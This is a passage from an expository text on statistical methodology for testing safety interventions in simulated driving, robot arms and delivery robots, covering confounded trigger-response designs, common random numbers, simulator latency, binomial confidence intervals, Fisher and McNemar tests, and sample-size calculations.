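An experiment that varies both the trigger and the response has four conditions, because either trigger (the system's own detector or a fixed starting point) can be paired with either response (the tested method or random actions). The following figures are invented.

| | Tested response | Random response |
|---|---|---|
| Own trigger | 60% | 28% |
| Fixed trigger | 90% | 30% |

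The tested response beats random actions by 32 points with the detector and by 60 points with the fixed trigger. Replacing the detector with the fixed trigger allows more time to act, which adds 30 points for the tested response but only 2 for random actions. How much a late detector hurts therefore depends on what the system would have done with an earlier alarm, so neither the detector nor the response has a single effect independent of the other.

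Maguire and colleagues ran all four combinations of trigger and response, but they changed the speed along with the trigger. A complete design would have needed eight conditions.

| Speed and trigger | Module | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h, own detector | 71% | 24% |
| 20 km/h, fixed | not run | not run |
| 30 km/h, own detector | not run | not run |
| 30 km/h, fixed | 68.8% | 25% |

Both the speed and the trigger changed, so the 2.2-point difference between 71 and 68.8 doesn't isolate the effect of the detector. The higher speed may have lowered the module's result by 20 points and the fixed trigger may have raised it by 18, or neither may have mattered. Filling in either of the two missing rows would separate the two effects. Each row takes 360 runs, at 20 runs per scenario.

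Within the 20 km/h series, the alarm distance varied from run to run, but both conditions used the same detector and were identical until it raised the alarm. The module and the random actions therefore had the same expected starting distance from the obstacle, although with 20 runs per scenario, one of them may by chance have had slightly more favorable alarm distances. Timing becomes a systematic problem when the compared methods use different detectors, or when the trigger can fire repeatedly and the first response affects when it fires again.

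### The same rule with four different responses

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an intervention that can trigger repeatedly. A simulated robot arm carries a metal can past a charged battery, and the can could cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. Before each movement, a filter calculates where the can would be over the next three control steps and rejects the movement if the can would come within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

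Cao and colleagues kept this rule and its margin and changed only what the robot did after a rejection. The arm stays where it is under holding, and moves the can away from the terminals under retreat. The other two responses are meant to stay close to the movement the policy chose. Sampled search goes through a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those most like the rejected movement, and takes the first one the rule allows. Barrier projection calculates a small correction that keeps the movement permissible.

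Each filtered condition had 192 episodes with matching seeds. An episode counted as hazardous if the can came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at any point.

| Response to a rejection | Hazardous episodes | Tasks completed | Share of steps with a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.9% | 44.8% | |
| Holding | 3.6% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 1.6% | 42.7% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 14.1% | 46.9% | 1.7% |
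| Sampled search | 21.9% | 50.0% | 3.5% |

With the same trigger rule, the risk ratio ranges from 0.06 for retreat to 0.81 for sampled search. Cao and colleagues explain that a small correction leaves the can close to the forbidden zone, so the next movement could easily take it inside. Holding is nearly as safe as retreat but makes the robot almost useless. Judging by the rejection rate, this is probably because an arm that stays put will often propose the same forbidden movement again.

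The rejection rates also reveal a limit of this design. The conditions are identical until the first rejection, so with matching seeds that rejection should come at the same moment in all of them. After that, the arm is in a different place in each condition, so the rule fires at different times. The experiment therefore shows which response works best with this rule over a whole task, which is what an engineer needs to know. To find out which response is best in a given state, Cao and colleagues would have had to return to the moment of the first rejection and try all four responses from there.

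They also compared trigger rules, and nearly drew the wrong conclusion because the rules intervened at different times. A stricter rule rejects a movement if the can would come near *either* terminal. With a margin of 5 millimetres and retreat as the response, 8.0% of episodes remained hazardous under the stricter rule and 31.2% under the original. But a can on its way to both terminals normally gets close to one first, so the stricter rule simply intervenes earlier. When Cao and colleagues gave each rule a suitable margin (10 millimetres for the stricter rule and 20 for the original), 1.6% of episodes remained hazardous under both.

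A second policy with a different task produced a similar ranking of the responses, but the effects were smaller. Without a filter, 9.4% of episodes were hazardous. With the stricter rule, retreat reduced this to 6.2%, and the other three responses left it unchanged.

### Returning to a saved state

In a simulator, the most direct way to start every condition in the same state is to save that state and reload it for each response. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) does this to find out how a robot could have avoided a failure. It restores the simulator to the state in which the robot chose a particular action, substitutes a different action and lets the policy continue until that stage of the task succeeds or fails.

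The saved state has to be complete. For simulated robots, the state that *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) saves includes the positions and speeds of the joints, the simulation time, the number of steps taken and the state of the random-number generator. To test software agents, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) copies an entire virtual computer, including its processor state, memory and disk, and runs each proposed action in a separate copy.

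If a simulator can't save its state, experimenters can replay the run instead. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a simulator of social behaviour, restarts with the same seed and repeats all recorded actions up to the branching point, after which the runs may diverge. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers, so reusing it gives the same sequence.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, ran each of 186 short scenes in CARLA three times. They wanted to test whether video models can predict what a driver would have seen after a different action, and for that they needed to know the right answer. All three runs begin with the same 1.5 seconds, and the next second differs:

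- In one run, the car follows its original course and something happens, for example a vehicle emerges from a side street.
- In another, the same vehicle emerges, but the test car accelerates, slows down or stops.
- In the last, the test car makes the same change, but the vehicle stays in the side street.

Safety tests rarely include a run like the last one, but it would be useful because it shows what the manoeuvre does when the danger never occurs, as in a false alarm.

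The three runs differed slightly even before they branched, because the simulator did not render every image identically. An automatic check of the images flagged 19 of the 186 scenes, partly because some of the differences it was meant to detect were barely larger than this rendering noise. Such small differences could affect the 2021 module, which uses pixel errors to determine when and how to act. Its autoencoder also draws random numbers for every image, so even two identical images can produce slightly different errors.

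Zhang and colleagues scripted the other vehicles' movements in advance, which makes the runs easy to match but limits how long the comparison remains valid. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down keeps walking in the scripted replay. They therefore restrict the method to about a second, roughly the time people need to react. The 1.5-second response in the 2021 experiment is slightly longer, but its obstacles were stationary and couldn't react.

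Saved states can also combine a realistic trigger with a fair comparison. An experimenter could run the detector, save the simulator's state at each alarm and start every response from each saved state. All responses would then start from the same alarm distances, and these would be the distances that occur in practice, about eight metres on average at 20 km/h. The only emergencies still left out would be those the detector missed.

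### When the same seed no longer gives the same run

Two conditions that start from the same seed often stop sharing the same random events once an intervention changes what happens. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using a simulated epidemic with two people who never meet. The program draws a random number to decide whether person 1 becomes infected. If person 1 is infected, it draws another for the incubation time. Either way, it then draws a number for person 2.

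Suppose the sequence is 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, and a person becomes infected if the number is below 0.5. A vaccine lowers this limit to 0.1 for person 1.

| Random number | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Person 1 becomes infected | Person 1 stays healthy |
| 0.2 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 becomes infected |
| 0.7 | Person 2 stays healthy | Not used |

When person 1 was vaccinated, the program skipped one random draw, so person 2 got a number that was previously used for something else. As a result, vaccinating person 1 seems to have made person 2 ill.

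The random-action control is particularly prone to this problem. In the CARLA experiment, it needs two random numbers at each of 30 time steps. If a simulator takes these from the same sequence that controls its pedestrians, the pedestrians will behave differently than in the no-action run with the same seed. A pedestrian may then step in front of the car in only one of the runs, for reasons unrelated to the car's actions.

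Average success rates over many independent seeds remain valid, as Buffalo and colleagues stress. What suffers is the comparison of individual pairs. Experimenters can no longer tell which collisions an intervention prevented and which it induced, because some of the differences within pairs are accidents of numbering. They also lose precision. For *M* pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated effect is

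(1/*M*) · [Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)]

*Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes with and without the intervention. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers for the same events, their outcomes tend to rise and fall together. This positive covariance makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the runs start using different random numbers for the same events.

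A common partial remedy is to give each type of event its own sequence, for example one for pedestrians and another for the random-action control. An extra steering command then no longer affects the pedestrians, but an extra pedestrian still affects all those who come later. The full remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

*U* = *g*(seed, event)

Each random number might have a label such as "pedestrian 4, time step 212", so that this pedestrian gets the same number at that moment whatever has happened before. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) used an earlier method of keeping the numbers aligned in disease models. The method made comparisons more precise, most of all in small populations but also in one of 10,000 people.

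The experimenter has to decide which events count as the same across conditions. Suppose the car brakes, reaches a crossing two seconds later than it otherwise would, and meets a different pedestrian. The random number that determines whether a pedestrian steps out could be assigned to the person or to the encounter at the crossing. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a patient sees a different nurse, and conclude that no program can make this choice automatically. The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to hold constant.

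As a simple test, they also suggest adding a placebo that draws random numbers but changes nothing else. If the outcomes differ from those without the placebo, the runs aren't properly matched, though identical outcomes don't prove that they are. The equivalent for a safety module would be to let it compute its full response and then discard the commands. The car should then do exactly what it does in the no-action control.

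### Choosing the moment, or several moments

A fixed trigger starts every response at the same point, but the experimenter's choice of that point can decide the result. The two braking responses from the beginning of this section need 6.9 and 5.0 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If they start eight metres from the obstacle, both always succeed, and at four metres both always fail. At six metres, the stronger one always succeeds and the weaker one always fails. An experimenter could truthfully report a difference of either 0 or 100 percentage points, depending on the starting distance.

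This needn't involve bad faith. Developers naturally test a method at a distance where it works and the problem still looks difficult, which is also where it compares best with competing methods. Maguire and colleagues don't report the starting distances in their 30 km/h series, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on those distances.

The remedy is to repeat the comparison at several starting points, chosen before the results are known. For the CARLA car, these might be 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres from the obstacle. Each response then has a curve instead of a single percentage. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on the starting point. If they cross, one response is better for late alarms and the other for early ones, so the choice depends on when the detector tends to raise the alarm.

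The trigger that Zhong and colleagues designed suggests a range for these starting points. It predicts how the vehicles will move over a short period. The driving model stays in control as long as braking on the current path would still prevent a collision. The expert takes over when braking is no longer enough but a different path or speed would still work. Later, no workable manoeuvre may be left. Starting points from all three stages would show where each response stops working.

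### When the world keeps moving during a decision

Two responses that start at the same moment can still take effect at different times if one takes longer to compute. This delay has no effect in many simulators, because they pause until the next command arrives. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the pause matters, using eight AI models that guide a delivery robot through a simulated city. In the paused mode, pedestrians and vehicles move only while the robot acts, whereas in the real-time mode they also move while the model decides. Each model completed the same 36 crowded routes in both modes.

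The robot reached its destination on 91.3% of routes in the paused mode and 94.1% in real time. But the share of routes without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and the average number of collisions per route rose from 3.31 to 40.68. The table shows three of the models and the average of all eight.

| Model | Time per decision in real-time mode | Collisions per route, paused | Collisions per route, real time |
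|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 s | 3.28 | 18.94 |
| Inkling | 31.2 s | 1.22 | 36.64 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 s | 2.69 | 78.36 |
| Average of all eight | 18.9 s | 3.31 | 40.68 |

Inkling had the fewest collisions of all eight models in the paused mode, and Fable had the fewest in real time. Grok had fewer collisions than average in the paused mode but the most in real time.

About 34 of the 41 collisions per route happened while the robot stood waiting for a decision, mostly because pedestrians walked into it. The simulator can count a long contact several times, so the totals are probably too high. But collisions during the robot's own actions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38, presumably because the scene had changed since the model's last observation.

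The modes also differed in their instructions. In the real-time mode, the models read that the world keeps moving and that longer moves are riskier. The models chose shorter moves and so made more decisions, 59.7 per route instead of 46.4, which gave pedestrians more opportunities to bump into the robot. The increase in collisions is therefore the combined effect of the moving world and the different instructions.

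Raising the models' reasoning effort above its default level in real time didn't reduce collisions overall in Xu and colleagues' tests. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per route, but those during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

The 2021 experiment seems to correspond to the paused mode. In each frame, the module receives an image and chooses an action, and then the simulator advances by a twentieth of a second, however long the choice took. If each decision took a fifth of a second to compute on a real car, the car would travel 1.7 metres at 30 km/h before the first action, and the 30 decisions would take six seconds instead of 1.5. Random actions take almost no time to compute, so this delay would affect them much less, and the module's lead over them would probably shrink.

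Experimenters can impose the same delay on every method to compare how well each chooses its actions without ignoring delay. Xu and colleagues did this when they trained a small model on their simulator, using a fixed delay of three seconds, roughly what the untrained model needed. On 16 new routes, each run with two seeds, the untrained model had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres of progress. A version that imitated an expert had 6.7, and the best version, which had also learned from its own attempts, had 2.0. Since the delay was equal, the improvement came from the choice of actions. Part of the improvement came from the best version advancing 2.9 metres per decision instead of 0.6, so it spent less time standing among the pedestrians.

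## How much twenty repetitions can show

At 30 km/h, the module that Maguire and colleagues tested avoided the vending machine in 17 of 20 runs. Another 20 runs might have given 14 successes or 19, because the car's speed, the module's first guess and the autoencoder's output all vary a little from run to run. An engineer wants to know the true success rate, meaning the share of successes in an unlimited number of runs, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate of it.

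The usual methods assume that each run either succeeds or fails, that the chance of success is the same every time, and that no run affects another. These assumptions are reasonable for repetitions of one scenario in a simulator, but doubtful when an experimenter combines runs from different scenarios.

### The range around a success rate

A method that fails in all 20 runs could still have a true success rate of about one in six. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is 36% for a true rate of 5% and less than 0.1% for a true rate of 30%. It is 2.5% for a true rate of 16.8%, which is the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval (Clopper and Pearson, 1934).

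For *k* successes in *n* runs, the ends of the exact interval are the rates *p*ₗ and *p*ᵤ that satisfy

P(*k* or more successes | *p*ₗ) = 0.025 and P(*k* or fewer successes | *p*ᵤ) = 0.025

If experimenters repeated the whole series many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The US standards institute NIST describes how to find the interval's two ends by computer.

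Wilson's interval is an approximation that is usually a little narrower. With *p̂* for the observed success rate and *z* = 1.96, it runs between

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). The table compares all three for 20 runs.

| Successes in 20 runs | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Simple textbook interval |
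|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 0% |
| 5 | 8.7% to 49.1% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 6.0% to 44.0% |
| 10 | 27.2% to 72.8% | 29.9% to 70.1% | 28.1% to 71.9% |
| 15 | 50.9% to 91.3% | 53.1% to 88.8% | 56.0% to 94.0% |
| 20 | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The textbook formula fails badly when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 20 successes in 20 runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula also has problems at less extreme rates and that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted". Following their work, the manual for NIST's statistics program Dataplot recommends Wilson's interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs.

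Some reports use a one-sided limit instead, which puts the whole 5% error on one side. After 20 runs without a failure, the one-sided upper limit for the failure rate is 13.9%, compared with 16.8% for the two-sided interval. The survey *Physical AI* gives both figures and warns that they follow different conventions. A quick approximation for the one-sided limit is 3/*n*.

Calculating the interval also requires the number of runs. Maguire and colleagues report a 0% success rate for the no-action control in the CARLA experiment but do not give a separate number of runs for it. A single collision would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 97.5%, five in a row with up to 52%, 20 with up to 16.8% and 100 with up to 3.6%. The missing number hardly matters here, because an autopilot that ignores obstacles and follows its lane will hit a stationary vending machine practically every time.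 With moving traffic, the outcome would depend more on chance, and a 0% success rate would be hard to interpret without the number of runs.

### A full calculation for the vending machine

Random actions avoided the vending machine in 14 of 20 runs, three fewer than the module. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. It starts from the assumption that the two methods are equally good. The 40 runs contained nine collisions, and under this assumption each of the 40 runs was equally likely to be one of them. The chance that exactly *x* of the nine belong to the module is

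C(20, *x*) · C(20, 9 − *x*) / C(40, 9)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 273,438,880 ways to choose nine runs from 40. The module had three collisions, and results more favourable to it would have been two, one or none.

| Collisions for the module | Collisions for random actions | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 44,186,400 | 0.1616 |
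| 2 | 7 | 14,728,800 | 0.0539 |
| 1 | 8 | 2,519,400 | 0.0092 |
| 0 | 9 | 167,960 | 0.0006 |
| Total | | 61,602,560 | 0.2253 |

An equally large gap in favour of random actions would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the total, giving a *p*-value of 0.45. This means that if the module were no better than random actions, a gap of three or more runs in either direction would still appear in 45% of such experiments.

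This does not show that the two methods are equally good. An interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 11 percentage points in favour of random actions to 39 in favour of the module. The 20 runs are compatible with the module having no advantage, and also with an advantage almost as large as the module's average.

The next table shows the results of the same test for every scenario, along with the number of successes for the module and for random actions. The test treats the runs as unpaired.

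| Scenario | Successes at 20 km/h (20 runs each) | *p*-value | Successes at 30 km/h | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, green car | 16 and 2 | 0.00002 | 82 and 5 of 100 | below 0.00001 |
| 2, garbage container | 13 and 4 | 0.010 | 18 and 5 of 20 | 0.00007 |
| 3, motorcycle | 15 and 7 | 0.025 | 15 and 2 of 20 | 0.00007 |
| 4, red car | 15 and 10 | 0.19 | 16 and 5 of 20 | 0.001 |
| 5, vending machine | 15 and 5 | 0.004 | 17 and 14 of 20 | 0.45 |
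| 6, blue car | 9 and 1 | 0.008 | 11 and 8 of 20 | 0.53 |
| 7, cash machine | 15 and 6 | 0.010 | 14 and 5 of 20 | 0.010 |
| 8, orange car | 14 and 5 | 0.010 | 10 and 3 of 40 | 0.07 |
| 9, street sign | 16 and 3 | 0.00009 | 23 and 7 of 40 | 0.0004 |

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. Fourteen of the 18 comparisons meet this standard. The four exceptions are the red car at 20 km/h and the vending machine, blue car and orange car at 30 km/h.

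Comparing the separate intervals by eye is a poor substitute for the test, because two success rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For the motorcycle at 20 km/h, the difference is significant although the exact interval is 51% to 91% for the module and 15% to 59% for random actions.

The same test can check whether the module really did better against smaller obstacles at 30 km/h. The module succeeded in 23 of 40 runs with the street sign and 10 of 40 with the orange car at the same place, which supports this (*p* = 0.006). The cash machine runs add little evidence, because the module succeeded in 14 of 20 with the cash machine and 11 of 20 with the blue car (*p* = 0.51).

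### Eighteen tests at once

If an experimenter runs 18 independent tests and no real effect exists, each test still has up to a 5% chance of appearing significant, and the chance that at least one does is as high as 60%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the significance limit from 0.05 to 0.0028, and seven of the 18 comparisons remain significant. Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms but relaxes the limit slightly after each significant result, which adds an eighth comparison, the vending machine at 20 km/h.

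The correction matters for claims about particular scenarios. The *p*-value of 0.010 is weaker evidence that the module beats random actions against the cash machine than it would be if this had been the only test, rather than one of 18.

The claim that the module is better overall doesn't depend on any single scenario. Of the 18 comparisons, 14 were significant, whereas chance would produce at most one on average if the module made no difference. The module was also ahead in all nine scenarios at both 20 km/h and 30 km/h. If each scenario were a fair coin toss, the chance of that happening at one speed would be 1 in 512.

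### Twenty runs of one scenario are not twenty scenarios

The 180 runs per method at 20 km/h contain only nine different situations, each repeated 20 times. A method that happens to suit one situation will do well in all 20 of those runs, so putting all 180 runs into a single test would give a misleadingly tiny *p*-value. More repetitions measure the success rate in that situation more precisely but provide no information about other situations.

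Treating each scenario as one observation is a better way to judge how the module might do in others. At 20 km/h, the module's advantage over random actions ranges from 25 to 70 percentage points across the nine scenarios and averages 47, with a standard 95% interval of 37 to 58. At 30 km/h, it averages 44 points, with an interval of 26 to 62.

With 20 runs per method, chance alone would make the measured advantage vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 13 points, even if the true advantage were the same in all of them. The observed standard deviation at 20 km/h was also about 13 points, so these results give no reason to think that the module's advantage at that speed depends on the obstacle. At 30 km/h, it was 24 points, about twice what chance would produce, so the advantage there probably does depend on the scenario.

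Even nine may overstate the number of independent observations, because the scenarios share five places in the town. Averaging the scenarios at each place leaves five observations and widens the interval for 30 km/h to between 19 and 75 points, which is still well above zero. This is the most cautious of these calculations, and it supports the conclusion that the module does better than random actions in situations of this kind. The experiment did not include moving obstacles or other towns, so the conclusion does not extend to them.

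The scenarios at 30 km/h also had unequal numbers of runs, so their results differ in precision. The module's 82% in scenario 1, from 100 runs, has an exact interval of 73% to 89%, while its 80% in scenario 4, from 20 runs, has an exact interval of 56% to 94%. Pooling all the runs would raise the module's advantage from 44 points to 51, because scenario 1 has both the most runs and the largest gap. Averaging over scenarios prevents scenario 1 from counting more than the others, but it gives the imprecise results as much weight as the precise one.

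The additional runs also went where they were least needed, since a gap between 82% and 5% would normally be obvious after ten runs per method. Maguire and colleagues do not explain why the numbers differ.

Research on robot arms offers a much larger example of the difference between repetitions and situations. LIBERO is a popular benchmark of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one model on it with 50 repetitions per task, and the model succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 attempts, or 96.75%. The simple interval extends less than one percentage point in either direction. The same model then tried 10,030 altered versions of the tasks once each, with changes to things like the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction, and succeeded in 80.03%. The narrow interval was correct for the original tasks, but it didn't measure how well the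 model would do on altered ones.

A single task can also distort a group's average. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. The best policy succeeded about 20% of the time on seven-step tasks but never on slightly shorter or longer ones. The difference arose because the seven-step group was dominated by one task, which involved repeatedly putting similar cubes and blocks into a bin. More repetitions would have confirmed the 20% without showing that this task was the cause.

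### How many runs a difference requires

Before an experiment, researchers can estimate how many runs they need from the smallest difference they want to detect. For two methods with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of runs per method is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that the experiment will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To separate 60% from 70%, the formula gives

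7.85 · (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

*Physical AI* gives about 356, using a slightly different estimate of the variance. Both figures assume independent runs and a single comparison. The number rises if runs from the same scenario resemble each other or the experimenter makes several comparisons.

Halving the difference between the success rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 70% one takes only about 21 runs per method. The 20 repetitions in the CARLA experiment were therefore a sensible choice for detecting an advantage as large as the module's average, but too few for the closer comparisons. If the true success rates against the vending machine at 30 km/h were the observed 85% and 70%, a reliable test would need about 120 runs per method. For the blue car, with rates of 55% and 40%,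 it would need about 170.

If random actions succeed in 5 of 20 runs, the tested intervention needs at least 13 successes in 20 runs for Fisher's test to give a *p*-value below 0.05; with 12, the *p*-value is 0.054. An intervention that raised the true success rate from 25% to 45% would usually fail this test.

### Paired runs

When both methods start from the same saved state or seed, many pairs of runs will have the same outcome because the situation is easy or hopeless for both. These pairs say little about which method is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that disagree. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the tested method succeeds and *c* the number in which only the control succeeds. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, and the *p*-value is

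2 · Σ C(*b* + *c*, *i*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed from *i* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

(or 1 if the formula gives more than 1).

Six disagreements that all favour the same method give a *p*-value of 2/64, or 0.03. Five give 0.06, which is not enough for significance at the 0.05 level. Pairing would not have made the result for the vending machine at 30 km/h significant. The best case was three disagreements, all favouring the module, which would have given a *p*-value of 0.25.

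With more runs, whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on how many paired trials had different outcomes. In 400 paired trials, 43 were hazardous with the robot-arm monitor Safe-Guard and 61 with a competing monitor. If the outcomes differed in 40 trials, 29 of those must have favoured Safe-Guard and 11 its competitor, which gives a *p*-value of 0.006. If no trial was hazardous with both monitors, the outcomes differed in 104 trials, and the *p*-value is about 0.1. The totals are consistent with either case. Safe-Guard's advantage over the policy alone, which had 108 hazardous trials, is significant however the outcomes were paired.

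Researchers who pair their runs should therefore publish the number of pairs with different outcomes as well as the totals. This is far from standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Both versions answer the same questions, so a paired comparison is the natural choice, but none of the sources reported the share of questions on which the two versions' results differed.

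### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If an experimenter carries out 20 runs per method, finds a *p*-value of 0.07 and adds another 20, testing again raises the chance of a false positive. A test with a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of about 8% when the experimenter checks once halfway and once at the end, and about 14% with five equally spaced checks. Fisher's test, McNemar's test and the intervals above all assume that the experimenter chose the number of runs without looking at the results.

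Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test that allows for repeated checks. Their work concerns physical robots, where someone has to put the objects back after every attempt and experiments often have only 10 to 60 trials. The procedure works as follows:

1. The experimenter sets the acceptable error rate, for example 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy.
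2. Each policy makes one attempt, and the experimenter updates the two counts of successes.
3. A decision rule, calculated in advance, shows whether these counts are enough to declare one policy better. If not, both policies make another attempt.
4. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a decision.

The decision rule divides the 5% allowance for false claims among all the possible stopping points. This keeps the total chance of a false claim below 5% whenever the new policy is no better than the old one, whatever their true success rates. The test stops early when the difference between the policies is large and uses more of the available trials when it is small. In experiments, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

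For the CARLA experiment, such a test could have ended scenario 1 after a small fraction of its 100 runs. The time saved would have allowed more runs with the vending machine and the blue car.

### The dispute over how many runs are enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning have argued for years about small numbers of runs. Their runs take much more computing time than repeated tests, because each one usually involves training a system from the beginning with different random numbers. Five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, so most published comparisons use only a handful of runs.

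In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as a separate study. The median score across the games, a common summary, varied so much that two studies of the same algorithm could easily disagree. Settling a comparison of medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

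Since that was impractical for most teams, Agarwal and colleagues recommended making better use of three to ten runs by reporting intervals instead of single numbers and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which varies less. They also advised against significance tests, because *p*-values of 0.04 and 0.06 represent almost the same evidence but lead to opposite conclusions. By that reasoning, the orange car's *p*-value of 0.07 at 30 km/h should count as moderate evidence for the module rather than as a failed test.

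Their intervals come from the bootstrap. A computer draws new samples from the observed runs, with some runs appearing several times and others not at all, and calculates the average of each sample. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. This works for almost any measure, but it can only reuse outcomes that occurred in the experiment. A policy that crashes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without crashing. If it does, every bootstrap sample consists of 20 successes and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, whereas the exact interval would start at 83.2%. Agarwal and colleagues found that their own bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs.

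In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 standard test problems, about 334,000 times for each combination, so that they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated 1,000 small studies at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true value. Depending on how a study weighted the test problems, the intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs. Where 10 were enough, the intervals were so wide that they could rarely show which algorithm was best. They concluded that researchers need at least 100 runs per algorithm and problem, 20 to 50 times as many as in much of the influential literature.

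The two groups agree that three runs are too few for close comparisons. Their numbers differ partly because one group used the interquartile mean, which ignores the worst quarter of the scores, while Jordan and colleagues used the ordinary mean to find out which algorithms work reliably. For a safety intervention, the worst runs are the collisions it is meant to prevent, so they need to be counted. Jordan and colleagues also counted two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlapped, which is stricter than testing the difference directly.

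They also draw different practical conclusions. Jordan and colleagues doubt that most teams will ever have the resources to produce reliable rankings, and would rather see more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Giving the module shuffled camera errors would be one such experiment, and a few dozen runs would be enough to show a large drop in its success rate. Saving computation is also a much weaker reason for using few runs in the CARLA experiment than in Atari, because the CARLA autoencoder needed training only once and each further run took a short simulated drive.

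### What robotics researchers do now

Yang and colleagues used ten attempts per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for a single task when the success rate is near 50%. They therefore compared policies only on groups of tasks, and recommended at least 100 attempts per task for drawing conclusions about individual tasks. That reduces the margin to about ten points, but a comparison of two policies on one task, with 100 attempts each, would still detect a difference between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

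These margins come from the simple textbook formula. For nine successes in ten attempts, it gives 90% plus or minus 19 points, so the range would extend to 109%. The exact interval is 55% to 99.7%.

The leading models on LIBERO now score so close together that even thousands of attempts may not separate them. The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) scored between 96.52% and 98.10%. By the formula above, distinguishing the highest score from the lowest would take about 1,600 independent attempts per model. Distinguishing the two models that scored 97.88% and 97.92% would take about two million each. According to *Physical AI*, Jiang and colleagues audited LIBERO results in 2026 and found that many published improvements were not statistically significant. The survey adds that this doesn't prove the models are equal, because an experiment that is too small can miss a real difference.

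The survey recommends reporting intervals, fixing the stopping rule in advance and matching the repetitions to the claim. Repeating the same test shows how much execution varies, but a claim about new places requires testing in more places. When runs share a task, a robot or a location, the survey recommends drawing bootstrap samples of whole groups of runs rather than single runs, so that the interval reflects the number of groups.

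Experimenters can also measure background variation directly by running the same cases twice. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) removed stray technical text from the instructions in thousands of altered LIBERO tasks and ran the models again. In 1,537 of the tasks, the instructions had no such text and so were identical both times, but the success rates still shifted by up to one percentage point. An improvement of half a point elsewhere in the same experiment could therefore be ordinary variation.

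Retraining adds more variation than retesting. *MINERVA* (2026), which describes very small models for LIBERO, trained one with about a million parameters three times with different seeds. Its scores ranged from 94.60% to 96.75%, even though each came from 2,000 attempts. The best of these small models came within 0.75 points of a far larger one, a gap about a third of the range produced by retraining. The larger model's score was based on only ten attempts per task.

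## Testing interventions on language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools. A customer-service agent might look up an order, check the shop's rules and then call a function to cancel the order. An intervention on such an agent may check a proposed call before it runs, undo a step so the agent can try again, or add a warning to the conversation.
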